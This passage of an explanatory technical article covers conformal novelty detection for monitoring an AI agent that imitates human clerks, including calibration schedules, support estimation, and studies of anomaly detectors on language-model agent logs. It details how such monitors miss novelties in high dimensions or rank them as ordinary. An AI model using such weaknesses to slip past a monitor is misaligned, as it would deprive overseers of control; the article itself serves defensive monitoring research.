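| Shuttle | 98% | 98% | 23% | 20% |
| Credit card | 68% | 61% | 23% | 20% |
| KDDCup99 | 75% | 68% | 23% | 17% |
| Digits | 42% | 10% | 27% | 17% |
| Mammography | 18% | 6% | 29% | 17% |

The protection loses almost no detections on the shuttle data, where the score separates outliers very well, but it loses three quarters of them on the handwritten digits.

### Many tests with one calibration set

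The shop may also want to know whether a whole day's work looks human, even if no single action stands out. The usual tool is *Fisher's combination test*, which combines $m$ p-values into the total $-2\sum_i \ln p_i$ and raises an alarm if it is too large. The standard cutoff assumes independent p-values, but the shop's p-values all depend on the same calibration set. If the calibration tickets happen to be unusually orderly, every ordinary action will look a little odder than it is, and Fisher's test will add up this error across thousands of actions.

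Bates and colleagues prove that any two of these p-values have a correlation of $1/(n+2)$ when the actions are ordinary, and so do their logarithms. With 1,000 calibration examples the correlation is only about 0.001. But the variance of a sum includes a contribution from every pair, so it grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)/(n+2)$, or about $1+\gamma$, where $\gamma = m/n$. When $m$ and $n$ are large, the probability of a false alarm is therefore close to

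$$\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}\right),$$

where $\bar\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$, and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the value it exceeds with probability $\alpha$. For a 5% test, $z_{1-\alpha}$ is 1.645. With three times as many test points as calibration points, the square root is 2, and the test errs 20.5% of the time. For the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets, it errs at least 71.7% of the time. As $\gamma$ grows the average error approaches 50%. Bates and colleagues derive a corrected cutoff that restores the 5% level on average.

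The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the share of false alarms among all alarms, does not have this problem. With conformal p-values, it amounts to lowering a threshold $t$ on the score as far as possible while the estimated number of false alarms stays below a fraction $\alpha$ of all alarms. Suppose that $R$ test scores and $C$ calibration scores are at or above $t$. The procedure requires

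$$m\,\frac{1+C}{n+1} \le \alpha R.$$

If $V$ of the $R$ alarms are false, the false share is therefore

$$\frac{V}{R} \;\le\; \alpha\,\frac{n+1}{m}\cdot\frac{V}{1+C}.$$

Let $m_0$ be the number of ordinary test examples, and suppose first that $t$ is fixed and that an ordinary example reaches it with probability $q$. Then $V$ has mean $m_0 q$. $V$ is independent of $C$, and the mean of $1/(1+C)$ is at most $1/((n+1)q)$. So the mean of $V/(1+C)$ is at most $m_0/(n+1)$, and the expected share of false alarms is at most $\alpha m_0/m$. A martingale argument extends this to the threshold the procedure picks from the data.

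Bates and colleagues' own proof instead shows that the p-values are positively dependent. Roughly, if one ordinary p-value is large, the others are more likely to be large too. Benjamini and Yekutieli had already proved that the procedure remains valid under this kind of dependence.

The procedure needs a whole batch of p-values before it can decide anything, so it suits an evening audit better than approving refunds one at a time. It also needs a lot of calibration data to catch a lone novelty, because the novelty's p-value must be at most $\alpha/m$. For a daily batch of 2,000 tickets at $\alpha = 0.05$, this requires at least 39,999 calibration examples.

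### How the number of demonstrations limits the threshold

The most permissive threshold that can still raise an alarm is the highest calibration score, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1/(n+1)$. Even this produces false alarms. Suppose that clerks settle $T$ further tickets. At least one of these triggers a false alarm exactly when the highest of all $n+T$ scores belongs to a new ticket. Every position is equally likely to hold the highest score, so

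$$P(\text{at least one false alarm}) = \frac{T}{n+T}.$$

To keep the chance of any false alarm over 1,000 actions to 5%, the shop needs 19,000 calibration examples. Any lower threshold would raise that chance. The 5% is again an average over calibration sets. If the shop wants 90% confidence that the chance is at most 5% with its own set, it needs about 45,000 examples.

The number of demonstrations required grows in proportion to $T$. At 2,000 tickets a day, or 730,000 a year, a 95% chance of no false alarms for a year requires nearly 14 million demonstrations. That is nineteen human decisions for every automated one, which is probably too many to make automation worthwhile.

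The shop can do much better if it accepts a few false alarms and keeps calibrating. Suppose it starts with $n = 1{,}000$ calibration examples and receives $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ more demonstrations. If it never updates the threshold, it should expect about 1,000 false alarms. If it instead tests each demonstration and then adds it to the calibration set, the expected total falls to about $\ln(1+T/n)$, or 7, because a demonstration tested against $k$ earlier examples sets a new record, and so raises a false alarm, with probability $1/(k+1)$. The chance of at least one false alarm is $T/(n+T)$, or about 99.9%, with or without updating.

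False alarms never stop completely. As long as an alarm remains possible, each new demonstration triggers a false alarm with probability at least $1/(n+1)$, and these probabilities sum to infinity over all $n$.

### Three schedules

A *schedule* is a rule for setting $\alpha$ as $n$ grows. The shop could keep $\alpha$ fixed, always use the highest calibration score as the threshold, or reduce $\alpha$ more slowly than $1/n$, for instance as $1/\sqrt{n+1}$. The table shows the average share of human actions that each schedule flags. The number in brackets is the rank of the calibration score used as the threshold.

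| Calibration examples | Fixed $\alpha = 5\%$ | Highest score | $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{n+1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5% (5th) | 1% (1st) | 10% (10th) |
| 9,999 | 5% (500th) | 0.01% (1st) | 1% (100th) |
| 999,999 | 5% (50,000th) | 0.0001% (1st) | 0.1% (1,000th) |

With $\alpha$ fixed at 5%, more data makes the threshold more accurate but doesn't reduce the share of human behaviour that the test flags. The test always flags the 5% that scores as oddest. If the score measures rarity, this 5% includes the clerk's correct refund of £400 after a phone case catches fire. The shop could have a million demonstrations, several of them showing this kind of refund, and still send the next one for review.

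The highest-score schedule flags less and less human behaviour, but one odd demonstration can widen what it accepts. Suppose the score is the size of the refund and a clerk once typed £3,000 instead of £30.00. If that ticket is in the calibration set, every refund up to £3,000 passes, and adding more correct tickets never lowers the threshold. Larger calibration sets are more likely to contain such errors. If one ticket in 10,000 has one, a set of 19,000 tickets has an 85% chance of containing at least one.

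Even with perfect records, the set of actions this schedule accepts may never converge to the clerks' support. The threshold rises towards the highest score that any human action can have, and the test accepts everything that scores lower. With the distance score from the earlier example, the £550 refund that no clerk would make passes however many tickets the shop collects. If human scores have no upper limit, the threshold eventually exceeds any fixed value.

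Reducing $\alpha$ more slowly than $1/n$ is a compromise. The share of human actions flagged still goes to zero, but the threshold depends on a growing number of calibration scores. With 9,999 examples and $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{n+1}$, the threshold is the 100th highest score, so one mistyped refund moves it by only one place. The relative error of the realised false-alarm rate also shrinks, because $n\alpha$ goes to infinity. Mistakes can still distort the threshold if they make up a constant share of tickets, because they eventually outnumber the scores above it. With one mistake in 10,000, this happens at about 100 million tickets. The schedule also starts out strict, flagging a tenth of human actions when $n = 99$.

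All three schedules rely on the new demonstrations being a fair sample of what clerks do. Different arguments apply to thresholds that change in response to live feedback and to agents that ask for help less often over time.

### Balls around the demonstrations

Devroye and Wise set their threshold by distance. Their estimate of the support is the union of balls of radius $r_n$ around the $n$ demonstrations,

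$$\hat S_n = \bigcup_{i=1}^n B(X_i, r_n).$$

The radius has to shrink to zero, because otherwise the balls would always extend past the edge of the support. But it can't shrink too fast. In $d$ dimensions, the expected number of demonstrations within $r_n$ of a typical human action is proportional to $n r_n^d$, and this must go to infinity or the estimate will still have many gaps.

*A Plug-in Approach to Support Estimation* (Cuevas and Fraiman, 1997) explains that, under conditions of this kind, the volume of the region where the estimate and the true support disagree goes to zero. This holds for a bounded support of any shape if the distribution has a density. This result doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because no number of demonstrations is enough for every distribution, and a very narrow gap in the support has almost no volume. Guaranteeing a speed of convergence usually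 requires further assumptions about the density and the shape of the support.

Shrinking the radius takes many more demonstrations in high dimensions. To halve it while keeping $n r_n^d$ constant, the shop needs $2^d$ times as many demonstrations, which is 4 times as many in two dimensions and 1,024 times in ten. *Asymptotic Normality in Density Support Estimation* (Biau, Cadre and colleagues, 2009) reports that, under suitable assumptions, a radius of order $(\ln n/n)^{1/d}$ gives the fastest convergence in *Hausdorff distance*, the greatest distance from any point of either set to the other set. The error then shrinks at the same rate as the radius, so someone with 5,000 demonstrations in ten dimensions would need almost 10 million to halve the error.

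Knowing more about the support's shape helps considerably. If a ball of known radius could roll along both sides of the support's edge, and the density doesn't fade to zero there, one can estimate the support as the set of points that no ball of that radius can cover without also covering a demonstration. According to *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function* (2019), this estimate's error falls like $n^{-2/(d+1)}$, so halving it in ten dimensions takes about 45 times as much data.

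The method also has a close connection with the conformal schedules. Let the nonconformity score be the distance to the nearest training demonstration, so that the threshold becomes the radius of the balls. If the demonstrations are spread evenly and $n$ of them are available for each of training and calibration, the chance that a new one has no neighbour within $r$ is about $e^{-c n r^d}$ for some constant $c$. Setting this equal to $\alpha$ gives

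$$c\,n r^d = \ln(1/\alpha).$$

With a fixed $\alpha$, $n r^d$ stays constant, which violates Devroye and Wise's condition. The holes get smaller as data accumulate, but they always add up to 5% of human behaviour. With $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{n+1}$, the right-hand side is about half of $\ln n$, and both conditions hold. Using the highest score as the threshold gives a radius of order $(\ln n/n)^{1/d}$, as the fastest Hausdorff rate requires. But this choice is fragile here too, because one stray calibration example a metre from all the training data gives every ball a radius of about a metre. The same example in the training set would add only one small ball.

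### Estimating the share of behaviour not yet seen

When actions come from a menu, the shop can shrink the radius to zero and accept only exact repeats. The false-alarm rate is then the *missing mass*, the total probability of the pairs of context and action that the clerks haven't yet produced. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is $N_1/n$, where $N_1$ is the number of pairs that appear exactly once. For the 5,000 coded tickets in the earlier example, the estimate is 12%.

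This estimate is accurate in absolute terms. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error between $0.608/n$ and $0.617/n$, which is a typical error of about 1.1 percentage points for 5,000 tickets. But an error of that size would be about 11 times as large as an estimate of 0.1%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator of the missing mass has a relative error that goes to zero for every distribution. For example, a shop with no unique tickets would get an estimate of zero even if a few one-in-a-million cases had yet to appear.

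*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) estimates that each additional observation changes the missing mass by $-2N_2/n^2$, where $N_2$ is the number of pairs that appear exactly twice. With 250 such pairs among the 5,000 tickets, each new ticket lowers the missing mass by about 0.002 percentage points. Another thousand tickets would therefore cut the false-alarm rate from 12% to roughly 10%, and the shop can judge whether this is worth the clerks' time.

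*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) extends the estimate to continuous actions. It uses the share of demonstrations that lie further than $r$ from every other demonstration to estimate the chance that the next human action falls outside Devroye and Wise's balls. On average, this estimate is too high by between 0 and $1/n$. But the paper's general error bound is loose, allowing an error of about 11 percentage points for 5,000 demonstrations at 95% confidence.

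A shop that mainly wants to avoid underestimating its false-alarm rate can use another of Maurer's estimates. The shop goes through the demonstrations in order and counts how many of the last $m$ were further than $r$ from all earlier ones. If none of the last 2,500 were, the missing mass is below about 0.35% with 95% confidence.

Both estimates concern demonstrations already collected. Predicting the missing mass before collecting a sample is harder, as Maurer shows with an example in a very high-dimensional space. Nearly all the demonstrations lie on a sphere of radius 1, far apart from one another, and a few lie at its centre. The balls have a radius slightly larger than 1. If the sample contains no central demonstration, the balls miss almost everything, but the ball around a single central demonstration covers the whole sphere. When the chance of sampling one is about a half, the missing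 mass is about as likely to be close to 100% as exactly zero.

### Training the score or calibrating it

Each new demonstration can improve either the score or the threshold, and the best split depends on the schedule. With a fixed $\alpha$, the calibration set can stop growing once the realised false alarm rate is accurate enough. A standard deviation of a tenth of $\alpha$ requires about 1,900 calibration examples at $\alpha = 5\%$ and 9,900 at 1%. After that, new demonstrations are more useful for training, because only a better score will catch more novelties. Bates and colleagues, in their experiments on real data, made the calibration set half the size of the training set, up to a maximum of 2,000 examples. A shop that sets the threshold at the highest calibration score to avoid any false alarms over $T$ actions has to keep adding calibration examples as $T$ grows. If $\alpha$ shrinks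 slowly, both sets need to grow.

The shop must not use the scores to decide which tickets go in which set. Moving odd tickets into the training set to improve the score would leave calibration tickets that look too ordinary, and the false alarm rate would exceed $\alpha$. Splitting by date is safer, because the theorem only requires the calibration examples to be exchangeable with new human actions. The shop can calibrate on its newest tickets and train on older ones, which may even be better than a random split if clerks' habits are gradually changing.

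Splitting the data does the most harm when the dataset is small. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2024) avoids a fixed split by training several models, each without some of the examples, and scoring every example with models that weren't trained on it. On a medical dataset with 223 records, this raised the share of anomalies caught by a nearest-neighbour score from 7% to around 60%. On a satellite dataset with 6,435 records, it made almost no difference. The method loses the finite-sample guarantee, because the ranking argument behind it doesn't hold when data is reused. In one of the paper's tests, a version of the method had a false discovery rate of 19% when the target was 10%.

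*Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2026) avoids the split and keeps the guarantee. The score is trained on the reference and test examples together, using a procedure that ignores their order, so the ranking argument still holds. The method replaces p-values with *e-values*, which are never negative and average at most 1 for an ordinary example, so large values are evidence of novelty. A version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for e-values controls the false discovery rate however the e-values depend on one another. But the shop would have to train a new score for each batch of proposed actions, which could be slow. Lee and colleagues also point out that a user could abuse random splitting by trying several splits and keeping the one that gave the most convenient alarms.

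After retraining the score, the shop has to recompute the threshold, even if the clerks' behavior hasn't changed. Suppose the score is the negative logarithm of an action's probability, and the new model doubles the probability of every human action. Every human score then falls by 0.69. If the scores have an exponential tail with rate 1, the old 5% threshold now flags only 2.5% of human actions, and it may also let more novelties through.

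The shop must also keep the calibration examples out of the retraining. A model that has memorised them gives them very low scores, and recalibrating on those scores would set the threshold so low that most new human actions would set off alarms. If the shop wants to train on its current calibration set, it should first collect a new one. The realised false-alarm rate will change a little with each new set, because it is a new draw from the beta distribution.

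### Which error each schedule controls

The shop should choose its schedule according to the error it most needs to limit.

| Schedule or method | Error it controls |
|---|---|
| Fixed $\alpha$ | The share of human actions flagged, on average over calibration sets |
| Fixed $\alpha$ with calibration-conditional p-values | The share of human actions flagged with the shop's own calibration set, with confidence $1-\delta$ |
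| Highest calibration score | The chance of any false alarm in the next $T$ human actions, which is $T/(n+T)$ |
| $\alpha$ shrinking more slowly than $1/n$ | The share of human actions flagged in the long run, which goes to zero without depending on one extreme score |
| Benjamini-Hochberg procedure | The expected share of false alarms among all alarms in a batch |
| Balls with $r_n \to 0$ and $n r_n^d \to \infty$ | The volume wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected, which goes to zero if the demonstrations have a density |

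Only the last row limits how much the shop wrongly accepts, and it gives no bound for any particular number of demonstrations.

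## Detection power in high-dimensional data

The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the novelty score is useless. With plenty of calibration data, the share of novelties caught at a given false-alarm rate depends entirely on the score. Good scores are hardest to find for images, robot trajectories, long emails and other actions that consist of many numbers, because such actions can be novel in so many ways.

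### A perfect model that misses 95% of novelties

Suppose each demonstration is a list of 10,000 independent numbers, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A novelty is generated the same way, but a fault then adds a fixed vector $\mu$ of Euclidean length 10. If the fault affects all the numbers equally, each moves by only 0.1.

Suppose also that the shop knows the demonstration distribution exactly and uses the negative log density as its score. For this distribution, that is half the squared norm $\|x\|^2$ plus a constant, so the test ranks examples by their squared norm. Among demonstrations, the squared norm has mean 10,000 and standard deviation $\sqrt{20{,}000} \approx 141$. The fault raises the mean by $10^2 = 100$ and the standard deviation to about 143. A 1% false-alarm rate requires a threshold of about 10,332, so the share of novelties caught is

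$$P(\|x\|^2 > 10{,}332) \approx \bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{10{,}332 - 10{,}100}{143}\right) \approx 5\%.$$

Now suppose someone knows the direction of the fault, $u = \mu/10$, and uses $u \cdot x$ as the score. This score is standard normal for demonstrations and has mean 10 for novelties. The 1% threshold is 2.33, so the test misses fewer than one novelty in 100 trillion.

Both tests have the same false-alarm rate. The squared norm does badly because it adds up the random variation of all 10,000 numbers, which swamps the fault. In $d$ dimensions, a shift of length $\delta$ raises the average squared norm by $\delta^2/\sqrt{2d}$ standard deviations, so the shortest detectable shift grows like $d^{1/4}$. For a shift of length 10 and a 1% false-alarm rate:

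| Numbers in each demonstration | Novelties caught by the squared norm |
|---|---|
| 100 | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 44% |
| 10,000 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2% |

The test that uses the direction of the shift detects nearly all novelties in all four rows, but its user has to know in advance how the agent will go wrong. If the fault instead shifts the data in a perpendicular direction, this test detects 1% of novelties, fewer than the squared norm does.

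Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that for essentially any score that gives different examples the same value, some novelties trigger alarms exactly as often as ordinary examples do, at every threshold. These novelties have the same score distribution as ordinary examples but differ in some other way. If the score is the squared norm, for example, one can keep the length of each vector but make them all point in the same direction. Unlike the earlier learnability theorems, this result holds even for someone who knows the demonstration distribution perfectly.

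### House numbers and photographs of animals

Flagging inputs to which a model assigns a low density goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Bishop. The method became more attractive when neural networks could generate realistic images, since some of these networks also give each image a density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested it on Glow, a network that converts images into Gaussian noise by reversible steps. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then computed its densities for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

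Glow assigned higher densities to the house numbers than to the photographs it had trained on. In bits per dimension, where lower means more likely, the averages were 3.386 for the training photographs, 3.464 for held-out CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.389 for the SVHN house numbers. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap between the last two averages is about 3,300 bits per image, which means a typical house number had a density roughly $2^{3{,}300}$ times that of a typical held-out photograph. If the shop calibrated this score on CIFAR-10, it would get the promised false-alarm rate but flag house numbers even less often than animals.

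Nalisnick and colleagues found the same problem in two other kinds of generative model, and in a model trained on images of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. The problem was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. It didn't occur in reverse, since a Glow model trained on house numbers gave them higher densities than it gave CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Is high density the wrong criterion?

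In the Gaussian example, the density is highest at the zero vector, but nearly all demonstrations have lengths between 98 and 102 because there is so little volume near zero. An imitator that always produced the average demonstration would output the zero vector and get the lowest possible nonconformity score.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that something similar explains the SVHN result. Their test asks whether the densities are *typical*, meaning neither too low nor too high. For a batch of $M$ examples, the score is

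$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) \;-\; \hat H\right|,$$

where $\hat H$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the training data.

This score always catches the imitator at the centre. For single examples with the shift of length 10, it catches about 3%, compared with 5% for the squared norm, because it divides its false alarms between two tails. If 25 examples all have the same shift, averaging them cuts the standard deviation of the squared norm from 141 to 28, and the test catches about 83% of such batches.

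The experiments also showed that detection depends strongly on batch size, and a monitor that must approve each refund before payment has a batch of one. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the typicality test flagged 42% of pairs of house numbers and all batches of ten, while flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. But even with batches of 150, it flagged only about 20% of those from CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with different categories. A different model, trained on clothing, gave letters nearly the same densities as clothing, and the test flagged 1% of batches of 25 letters.

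Zhang and colleagues reject the typicality explanation. Nobody expects a collection of animal and vehicle photographs to start including house numbers once it is large enough, but it would if house numbers had a high density under the distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs. The two sets would then overlap in support, and no test could separate them perfectly. They also argue that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. Consider 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The most likely single sequence is 100 heads, but it isn't typical, because nearly all sequences have about 75 heads. Replacing one of the typical sequences with 100 heads gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability. So the typical set being small and very probable doesn't justify flagging 100 heads. A gambler who suspects a two-headed coin has a good reason to flag that sequence, but the reason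 comes from a belief about how coins get rigged.

Their own explanation is error in the trained model, and a very small error is enough. Suppose there are a million equally likely ordinary examples and 10,000 possible novelties, and a model moves 1% of its probability from the ordinary examples to the novelties, spread evenly. Each ordinary example then has probability $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$ and each novelty $1.00 \times 10^{-6}$, so the model ranks every novelty above every ordinary example. Yet the error would be hard to notice from the model's samples, because 99% of them are ordinary, and its average log-likelihood on ordinary data falls only from −13.816 to −13.826. With 100 possible novelties, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to produce the same ranking.

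Other researchers have looked at why the errors favour house numbers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that models like Glow learn correlations between neighbouring pixels that are not specific to the training images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, emphasise how varied the novelties are. If novelties have distribution $q$ and the model has density $p$, the average score of a novelty is

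$$E_q[-\log p(x)] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + H(q).$$

The first term measures how badly the model fits the novelties, and the second is their entropy, a measure of their variety. Simple, repetitive novelties have low entropy, which can outweigh a poor fit.

These accounts are compatible. A perfect model would give zero density to anything outside the support, which makes the first term infinite. Entropy can therefore hide such novelties only if the model is wrong. Even a perfect model can fail on actions inside the support, as in the Gaussian example. An imitation agent can produce both kinds of novelty. Zhang and colleagues' explanation assumes disjoint supports, which they concede nobody can test.

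### What replaced raw likelihood

Another weakness of density as a score is that it depends on the scale used to record the data. If a model gives £10 refunds a density of 0.02 per pound and £400 refunds a density of 0.001 per pound, the larger refund looks odder. If the shop instead records the natural logarithm of each refund, each density is multiplied by the refund amount. The densities become 0.2 and 0.4, so the smaller refund looks odder. Le Lan and Dinh showed in 2020 that changes of this kind can rearrange densities arbitrarily, though a point outside the support stays outside.

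A ratio of two densities avoids this, because the change of units cancels. In the Gaussian example, the logarithm of the novelty density divided by the demonstration density is $\mu \cdot x - 50$, which ranks examples in the same way as the test that uses the true direction. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test with the same false-alarm rate detects more novelties. But the novelty density has to be chosen, and Zhang and colleagues describe three options: a model trained on corrupted copies of the data, a general-purpose image compressor, and a model of images in general. Each is a guess about what novelties look like, and the ratio is optimal only if the guess is right.

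*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several other fixes, including corrections for image complexity and a method called likelihood regret, but notes that all of them still reduce the model's output to one or a few summary numbers.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, offer another kind of score. One can add noise to a new image, have the model remove it, and measure how much the result differs from the original. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) shows why this reconstruction error can also be lower for novel images than for ordinary ones. This can happen even with the best possible denoiser for ordinary images, because the average novel error minus the average ordinary error is then the sum of two terms. The first is never negative and measures how much the two distributions differ after noise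 is added. The second measures how much harder novel images are to denoise, and it is negative if they are easier. Smooth, simple novel images can therefore have smaller errors on average than the training images, much as the house numbers had higher densities.

DUO adds a measure of how strongly features inside the network respond to small changes in the input. The combined score raised the average AUROC by about 6 percentage points over the best earlier methods and ran more than 30 times as fast as the strongest of them. AUROC is the probability that a random novelty scores higher than a random ordinary example. It can be fairly high even when a score detects few novelties at a low false-alarm rate. In the Gaussian example, the squared norm has an AUROC of 69% but catches only 5% of novelties at such a rate.

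DUO needs no examples of real novelties, but it selects features by how well they distinguish held-out ordinary images from rotated and flipped copies of those images. That choice is again a guess about novelty, though a mild one. DUO also uses the held-out images to tune and combine its two measurements, so a conformal guarantee would require further images to calibrate the finished score. Novello and colleagues describe a general division of labour in which research on out-of-distribution detection supplies the scores and conformal prediction is used to interpret them.

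### Learning the direction from novelties

If the shop has examples of novel actions, it can learn the direction instead of guessing it. In the Gaussian example, it could average $k$ labelled novelties and score new actions by how far they lie in the direction of that average. The average contains noise as well as the fault, so the mean score of new novelties is about $10/\sqrt{1+100/k}$ standard deviations above that of demonstrations. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the test catches about 9% of new novelties with one labelled example, about 75% with ten, and practically all with a hundred.

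In 2022, Liang and colleagues developed integrative conformal p-values for reference data that include labelled outliers. A simpler approach is to train a classifier on demonstrations and labelled outliers, then calibrate its output on held-out demonstrations. This adds no assumption to the false-alarm guarantee. The outliers affect only the score, so the guarantee holds even if they are old, unrepresentative or mislabelled. Detection power, however, does depend on which outliers are used. A score trained on past frauds will catch new frauds of the same kind, but it may be no better than chance at spotting an agent that misreads dates.

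Marandon and colleagues (2024) proposed AdaDetect, which needs no labels. As Lee and colleagues explain, it trains a classifier to distinguish one set of demonstrations from a pool that mixes the calibration examples with the new, unlabelled ones, and uses that classifier to compute the score. The calibration examples in the pool are ordinary, so including them dilutes the signal, but it also preserves the guarantee. As in the full conformal method described earlier, training must not depend on the order of the pool.

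Suppose the pool contains 1,000 calibration examples and 1,000 proposed actions, and 100 of the actions are novel, all shifted by a distance of 10 in the same direction. If the shop averages the whole pool and scores each member by how far it lies in the direction of the average, it catches about 44% of the novelties at a 1% false-alarm rate, without any labels. But if only one of the 1,000 actions is novel, the chance of catching it is about 1%. Adaptive scores are therefore useful when an agent repeats the same mistake, but they do little to catch a single disastrous payment.

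AdaDetect can also raise alarms over an agent's harmless habits. If the agent ends every email with "Kind regards" and the clerks rarely do, the classifier can distinguish the agent's actions from the clerks' by that phrase alone. AdaDetect might then flag all the agent's actions. These alarms would be statistically correct, because the actions don't come from the clerks' distribution, but the fraudulent refunds would be hard to find among them. The shop would have to decide which differences matter and remove features like the sign-off before training.

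### Using every demonstration for both tasks

AdaDetect still sets aside some demonstrations that the classifier treats as definitely ordinary, and these can't be used for calibration. The full conformal method of Lee and colleagues avoids this split. With $n$ demonstrations in all, it gives each proposed action $j$ the e-value

$$e_j = (n+1)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}\{S_{n+j} \ge T\}}{1 + \#\{i \le n : S_i \ge T\}},$$

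where $T$ is a threshold chosen from the data and the indicator in the numerator is 1 if the action scores at least $T$ and 0 otherwise. To keep the false discovery rate at most $\alpha$ among $m$ actions, the method raises the largest number of alarms $k$ for which at least $k$ e-values reach $m/(\alpha k)$.

For example, suppose a shop has 200 demonstrations and 100 proposed actions, and $\alpha$ is 10%. If three demonstrations score at least $T$, each action above the threshold gets an e-value of $201/4$, or about 50. The method flags these actions only if $1{,}000/k$ is at most that e-value, where $k$ is the number of actions above the threshold. It therefore flags all of them if there are at least 20, and none if there are fewer.

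The method can also choose the best of several models separately for each action without losing the guarantee, and one version handles a known change in the distribution of ordinary examples. Lee and colleagues applied the method to ordinary and malicious prompts for language models, and report that it had more power than earlier methods, especially when reference examples were scarce. It requires the demonstrations to be independent draws from one distribution, and the proposed actions to be independent of the demonstrations and of one another. Independence between actions is hard for an agent to meet, because one action often determines the next.

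### Actions that are unusual only in context

The £400 refund for a phone case is unusual only given the complaint. Wu and colleagues start with an ordinary score, such as the difference between the actual refund and the amount a model predicts from the complaint. They then estimate the share of scores in similar contexts that are lower, giving more weight to closer contexts. An error of £370 might be at the 90th percentile among all refunds but above the 99.9th among refunds for phone accessories. Finally, they rank this percentile among those of the calibration examples. This step ensures that the false-alarm guarantee holds even if the percentile estimates are poor.

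The experiments compared this method with an earlier localised method and with ordinary conformal p-values at a target false discovery rate of 20%. The figures here are for scores based on prediction errors.

| Dataset | Novelties caught, ordinary | Novelties caught, earlier localised method | Novelties caught, Wu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 57% | 62% | 79% |
| Bicycle rentals | 26% | 39% | 57% |

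The earlier localised method also exceeded its target false discovery rate on the bicycle data, reaching 24%. These gains are encouraging, but the tests were favourable. In the housing data, the "novelties" were the 10% of houses with the highest nonconformity scores in each of two price groups, so the experiment partly measured how well the method recovered its own kind of score. In the bicycle data, the researchers created the novelties by adding a large number to the rental counts.

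Each experiment also defined similarity by a single variable, the neighbourhood or the hour. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their way of weighting contexts is inefficient in high dimensions. Suppose 10,000 past contexts are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, and the shop compares each new context with those in a cube around it with sides of 0.1. In one dimension, the shop has about 1,000 neighbours for each comparison. In ten dimensions, it would find, on average, one neighbour per million searches. The shop could first reduce each complaint to a few features, but the method would then miss anything strange about the discarded features.

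The remedies make different demands on the data:

| Remedy | What the false-alarm guarantee requires beyond the split-conformal test | What the extra power depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on labelled outliers | Nothing, if the calibration demonstrations stay out of training | Future novelties resemble the labelled ones |
| AdaDetect | Training ignores the order of calibration and new examples | Similar novelties recur within a batch |
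| Full conformal detection | Training ignores the order of demonstrations and new examples, which must all be independent | A good training procedure, particularly when demonstrations are scarce |
| Localised p-values | Contexts have the same distribution in calibration and use | Many past contexts resemble the new one |

### Anomalies in the logs of language-model agents

A language-model agent's log records the agent's actions, their results and sometimes its written reasoning. Three studies from 2026 looked for anomalies in such logs, but none calibrated its threshold on held-out recordings of people doing the job.

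In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) defined normal behaviour using trajectories from two collections built for language-model agents. In one, each trajectory is a list of plain-language commands for work in fields such as banking and telecoms. The other contains harmless sequences of software calls. To create anomalies, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three invalid steps into normal trajectories, such as closing a music app halfway through a task that needs it.

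Standard outlier detectors did badly when given the average of the numerical representations of a trajectory's steps, because averaging hides one bad step among several good ones. Their best F1 score was 0.69. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of anomalies caught). The test set had 1,000 normal trajectories and 836 altered ones, so flagging everything would score about 0.63. An isolation forest scored lower, at 0.53.

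Trajectory Guard instead combines two measurements: how well a trajectory matches its task, and how well a network can reconstruct the sequence of steps. It reached an F1 of 0.92 on the altered trajectories, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.91. These figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 5%, but no theorem bounds it on new data, because Advani chose the threshold to maximise F1 on validation data with artificial anomalies. The detector also caught 86% of the anomalies in a security benchmark and 92% in logs from failed multi-agent systems. Neither collection contained normal trajectories, so false alarms could not be measured, and a detector that flagged everything would have caught 100%.

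In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took normal trajectories from AgentBank, a collection of mathematics, programming, web browsing and other tasks. They describe these as expert demonstrations, but kept only the 91.6% whose reasoning passed a model's check. "Normal" therefore means that a model approved the trajectory, whether or not a human produced it. To create each anomaly, they altered one step and had a language model continue from there. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to identify anomalous trajectories and the first wrong step in each.

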